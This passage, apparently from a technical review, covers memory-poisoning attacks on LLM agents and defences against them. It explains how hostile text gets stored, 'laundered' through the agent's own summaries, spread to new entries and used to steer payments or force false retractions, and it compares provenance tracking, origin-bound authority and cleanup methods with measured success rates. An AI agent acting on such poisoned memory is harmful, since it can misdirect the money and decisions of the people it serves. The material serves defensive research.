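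*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways hostile text can get into an agent's long-term memory. The agent may store something because the text tells it to, or because its own instructions say to keep whatever seems relevant. It may also pick up the text when it summarises a long session or turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

They tried such attacks on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the same model. The hostile content entered OpenClaw's memory in 34% of cases and Hermes's in 67%. Once stored, it affected a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes stores more freely and loads its memory into every session, whereas OpenClaw reads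 its memory only when the agent searches it.

Filters that look for hostile text miss much of this poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best overall caught 84% of the attacks with openly suspicious wording but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. A false certificate listing would belong to the second group.

After the agent restates the content, even a careful reader may not see where it came from. "Alder is acceptable" is now the agent's own sentence, with the agent named as its author. Security researchers call this loss of an untrusted origin "laundering".

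Restated content can also spread to more entries. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted hostile text in five memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and A-MEM, and followed it through later sessions. In 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned content, some of it came from entries that the system had written or altered after the attack. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range was 37% to 63%. Deleting the entry that first stored the text would have left those later copies in place.

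### Support and influence

When the clinic's agent learns that W is hostile, it can apply either of two tests to c. A support test checks whether c still has adequate grounds without W. The registry R still lists Alder, so the agent keeps c. An influence test checks whether W could have affected the writing of c. The agent had W in its context window when it wrote c, so under this test it withdraws c regardless of what R lists.

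The support test is right for c, because R and the email are enough, whatever first drew the agent's attention to Alder. It is less safe for d, because W may have influenced the choice of supplier without appearing among the reasons. It is even less safe for the plan p, because if the agent copied payment details from W into p, the registry's listing does not confirm them. If the attacker also planted the listing in R, the support was never independent.

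An influence test catches all of this, but it also withdraws a lot of sound work because it removes everything the agent wrote with W in the prompt. An attacker could exploit this by getting a page into as many prompts as possible and then letting the agent find out that the page is hostile.

For an honest mistake, such as a misprint in W, the support test is normally enough. After a deliberate attack, the agent can combine the two. It first suspends everything it wrote while W was in the prompt, and everything it derived from those entries. Then it works out each conclusion again from the remaining sources, keeping W and the suspended entries out of the prompt. If it concludes from R and the email that Alder is acceptable, it restores c without anything W may have added. This takes at least one model call for each suspended entry.

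Two designs from 2026 reduce the burden by applying an influence test only when the agent is about to take a consequential action. Until then, the agent can keep reading entries of doubtful origin.

### MemLineage

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory that records who wrote each entry and what the writer had read, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. It blocks sensitive actions, such as payments and outgoing emails, that trace back to untrusted sources.

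The user, the agent and each tool have their own private keys, and the program signs every entry with its writer's key. If someone alters an entry or forges a writer's name, the signature doesn't match and the program drops the entry before the agent sees it. The program also adds a fingerprint of each entry to a log that nobody can change without leaving a trace. To delete an entry, it adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original record in the log.

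Signatures don't prevent laundering, because when the agent summarises W, it signs the summary with a genuine signature. MemLineage therefore also stores an edge to each new entry from every entry that was in the prompt. Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the earlier entry influenced the new one. In the simplest setting, all weights are 1. Otherwise, a second language model scores them, or a program calculates them from the attention values of the agent's model, which requires access to that model's parameters.

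Each entry has a trust label, from 0 for trusted content to 3 for content from outside, and the program treats 2 and 3 as untrusted. A new entry c takes the worst label among the parents whose edges exceed a threshold τ:

label(c) = max { label(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

A JTMS keeps belief *a* if any of its justifications is valid. Here, one bad parent is enough to mark an entry, so the registry can't keep a note from being marked if the agent wrote it with W in its context.

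Ouyang and Hou prove that if every edge on a path from an untrusted entry exceeds τ, the entry at the end is labeled untrusted too. The proof goes edge by edge, since each strong edge passes the label to the next entry. The label stays with the content however often the agent rewords it, as long as no edge on the path is missing or too weak.

Before a sensitive tool call, the program checks the labels of the memory entries that the call draws on. If any entry is untrusted, the program can refuse the call, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again. It can also repair the call if an operator has specified which kinds of source may supply each important value. For example, if the recipient of a bank transfer may come from a trusted invoice but not from a stranger's note, the program replaces an attacker's account number with the one on the invoice.

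This repair restores a support test for individual values. Ouyang and Hou compared it with a cruder gate that blocks every sensitive action when any untrusted text is in view. Of 13 legitimate actions where trusted and untrusted text were mixed, the agent completed none with the cruder gate and nine with the value-by-value check, which also stopped the attacker's value in all 13.

### Three attacks and six banking pairs

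The main test used three scripted attacks:

| How the hostile content gets in | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a key that the memory doesn't recognise | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| Under the agent's own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent restates it, then acts on its own note later | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

The tests in the table used no language model, so each cell is a single yes or no. The table shows that the mechanism works when the edges are in place, but not how often they would be in practice. In a test with a real model, GPT-5.3-Codex summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in the next. It took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate with MemLineage could still be as high as 16%.

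Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks with attacks hidden in the data. They paired each of three banking tasks with two attacks. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on only one of the six pairs, so there was little for MemLineage to prevent. With MemLineage, no attack succeeded. The agent finished the user's task on two pairs without a defence, on four when MemLineage refused bad calls, and on five when it repaired them.

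They then deliberately weakened the agent by having it treat records returned by tools as trusted instructions. The attack now succeeded on all six pairs with no defence or with signatures alone, and on none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six tasks when bad calls were refused and four when they were repaired. AgentDojo has no memory across sessions, so these runs tested the gate but not the tracking of ancestry. The trusted values for the repairs came from the benchmark's answer key, but a real clinic would need a bank or invoicing system to supply them.

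### Why long chains need a low threshold

A high threshold may sound strict, but it weakens the protection because the program ignores more edges. To see how this depends on the length of a chain, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the scoring model becomes less confident with every restatement. The kth edge then has the weight

w_k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k − 1)

The last edge is the weakest, so the untrusted label reaches the end of the chain only if τ is below the last weight.

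| Steps in the chain | Weight of the last edge | Highest tested τ that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.630 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.216 | 0.10 |

Ouyang and Hou recommend a τ of at most 0.30 for three steps and 0.10 for five. Those are only the nearest settings they tried. By the formula, any τ below 0.441 would work for three steps, and any below 0.216 for five. In their introduction, they give 0.30 as the limit that a one-step test would suggest, but in their results 0.50 also works for one step. In the pump example without the registry, the plan is four steps from W and the last weight would be 0.309, so a τ of 0.30 would only just catch it.

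The decay is an assumption, since a script supplied the weights. A real scoring model compares each note with its immediate parents, and a fifth restatement may resemble the fourth as closely as the second resembles the first. But scores will vary, and a long chain is more likely to include one that is too low. With τ at 0, any edge with a positive weight counts, but the agent then has more notes labeled untrusted, including some that W barely affected.

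An entry with no strong edges is the more serious problem, because MemLineage labels it trusted by default. Ouyang and Hou show two ways this can let an attack through. The agent may write a note without declaring W as a parent when the program has no record of retrieving W. The scoring model may also give W a weight of 0.2 when τ is 0.3. A stricter setting refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without recorded parents, so it would block such actions based on the undeclared note. It would also block those based on a plain reminder that the user stored directly, until the user confirms it.

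### Authority that stays with the origin

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) argues that permission to act should not depend on anything an attacker can influence, including an entry's wording and edges that a language model has scored. In Louck's design, a monitor outside the model labels each entry by the channel it came through, such as the user's prompt, a trusted tool or a web page, without using its text. Content from the web can inform the agent but can't authorise a payment, a change of settings or the sending of data.

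Anything the agent derives from untrusted content is equally untrusted, however harmless it looks. This rule uses no weights or threshold, and it applies even when a trusted tool produces the output. For example, if the agent sends untrusted content W to a trusted translation service, the translation has no more authority than W.

An action based on untrusted content can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value in question, such as the supplier to be paid, or if the user approves that exact action. Agreement among web pages does not count as confirmation, however many there are. Each approval covers one tool, value and amount, and works once.

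This is stricter than a support test. Suppose the registry is a trusted source. If W influenced the choice of Alder, R alone isn't enough, so the agent has to find a second trusted source or ask the clinic. But if the agent has worked out the plan again from R without seeing W, no untrusted entry influenced the order and the monitor allows it.

Louck contrasts this with defences that rely on derivation edges, but the monitor still has to track whether the agent had read W when it wrote a note. It doesn't have to estimate how much W influenced the note, and it doesn't default to trusting the note when the evidence is weak. MemLineage applies nearly the same rule to the agent's notes when all its weights are 1.

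### What the proof and the tests cover

Louck checked the rule with a program that explores every state of a small model with three memory entries and up to two sessions. In all 3,270 reachable states, no untrusted entry led to a consequential action without two trusted sources or the user's approval. When the model instead decided by wording or by edges that an attacker could break, the program found a sequence of steps that violated this safety property. A further check of the rule showed that no single step can break the property. Louck extended the result to memories of any size with an argument by hand. The guarantee also depends on the monitor labelling channels correctly.

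Louck then compared five defences on eight models from six companies. The figures are percentages:

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundered attacks that succeed | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging the content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Following edges | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
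| Tracking within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The 47% figure comes from Louck's own version of an edge-based defence, which loses the edge when the agent paraphrases and then treats the paraphrase as trusted. MemLineage's simplest setting would keep that edge as long as the program logged the prompt. Louck also tested a stricter version on three models, which refuses any action whose origin is unclear. It cut the success rate of paraphrased attacks from 78% to 0%, but it also blocked every legitimate action of unclear origin. Attacks that went through a trusted tool still succeeded 74% of the time, because the edge led back to the tool and not to what the agent had fed into it.

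The main benchmark supplied the correct origin of every entry, which makes the zeros for origin-bound authority less surprising. Two further tests by Louck are more informative. In the first, Louck reproduced four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time on an unprotected agent and in none of 1,152 runs with the monitor. In the second, Louck ran the monitor on top of Mem0, which rewrites what it stores. Half of the attacks succeeded without the monitor and none of 96 succeeded with it. The agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate tasks with or without the monitor.

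The agent can still read and report what W claims, so it keeps useful recall. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) makes the same distinction. It counts an attack as successful if the agent treats a page's content as a permission or preference that nobody entitled to give it ever expressed, but not if the agent merely repeats what the page said. However, Louck's design does not prevent hostile content from biasing an answer, which a person at the clinic may then act on.

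The other drawback is that the clinic's agent has to ask for confirmation when it wants to act on outside information that two trusted sources don't back. Without the two-source route, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%, but nobody has measured how often two such sources exist for everyday purchases. People who get many confirmation requests may also start approving them without reading them.

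The sources must be independent too. When Louck had attackers take over two trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. If both sources belonged to the same organisation and the monitor had that information, it counted them as one source and no attack succeeded.

### Cleaning up after discovery

Refusing dangerous actions leaves the poison in memory. Removing the hostile entry can work well once someone has identified it. *MemPoison* (2026) deleted a known hostile entry and had the agent search its memory again. At three levels of difficulty, over 90% of the answers that had followed the poison became clean.

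Usually nobody has a complete list of the poisoned memories. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked poisoned agents to clean up their own memories without telling them what to look for. Across 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model, the agents removed the hostile content in 86.3% of cases but kept all the sound memories they were supposed to keep in only 62.5%, so they withdrew too much more often than too little. They succeeded at both in 56.1%. The agent program mattered as much as the memory system. With A-MEM as the memory system, agents on OpenClaw succeeded at both in 88% to 93% of cases, and agents on Hermes in 21% to 49%.

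Records of origin help here. *memorywire* (2026) reports a recovery test with 30 hostile entries, some of them laundered. The score rewards removing poison and keeping useful memories together:

score = harmonic mean(poison removed, useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison's return

Using the recorded origin of each entry worked best of the methods tested. Filters that look for suspicious content scored 0.036. Doing nothing and wiping the memory both score 0.

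Removing bad entries may leave the agent without information it needs. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* describes a case in which a corrupted record gave the wrong label for a button on a web page. The agent had derived a factual statement from the record, then a short answer from that statement, and stored both. Methods that only cleaned the memory deleted the bad entries but could not recover the right answer. The paper's method deleted all three entries, reran the affected steps with the correct label and wrote new versions of each, without losing any sound entries.

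If nobody recorded the lineage, the clinic can still use dates. An entry that the agent wrote before it read W, and hasn't changed since, cannot descend from W. Any other entry is suspect, so the agent has to rederive it or restore an older copy of the memory and lose months of work. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) instead probes the stored entries for signs of poisoning and lets the suspicious ones fade. It notes that poison is often so entangled with sound knowledge that removing the poison also damages the knowledge. Probing also can't establish that no poison is left. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends that recovery reports list which descendants were repaired and tested, which couldn't be reached, and what remains uncertain.

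### Who may retract a source?

An attacker can also cause a false retraction. Suppose a rival of Alder publishes a page claiming that the registry's listing is forged. If the agent believes it and has no other support for a, it withdraws a, c, d and p and may well order from the rival. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) lists overwriting correct memories as a way to manipulate an agent. Good dependency records make a false retraction more destructive, because the cascade reaches every descendant. Under an influence test, the agent also loses whatever it wrote with the registry in context.

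The agent should therefore record who made a retraction and on what grounds, as a JTMS can with its node "W is discredited". *SAFE-Mem* assumes that when several people share a memory, each person's statements are authoritative only about that person. Applied to retractions, this would let Alder withdraw its own price list but not the registry's listing. Louck's two-source rule could also apply to retractions, so that a stranger's page may prompt the agent to check the registry but can't discredit it.

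An agent can require stronger evidence for more serious actions. Holding an order for a day while someone phones the registry does little harm, so a weak report may be reason enough. The agent should stop using the registry as a source only on word from the registry's keeper or the clinic. Even a hold needs a time limit or a person to review it. Otherwise, a rival could stop the clinic from ever buying pumps by sending a new complaint each week.

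Mistakes also do less harm if the agent keeps the text of withdrawn entries so that it can restore them. *MutMem* (2026) has only one operation that permanently deletes memory, and the agent cannot call it. A verified administrator has to run it offline and type an exact confirmation, and the program then signs a receipt. For smaller changes, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends letting people see an entry's origin, its descendants and the state of any rollback, so that they can challenge it.
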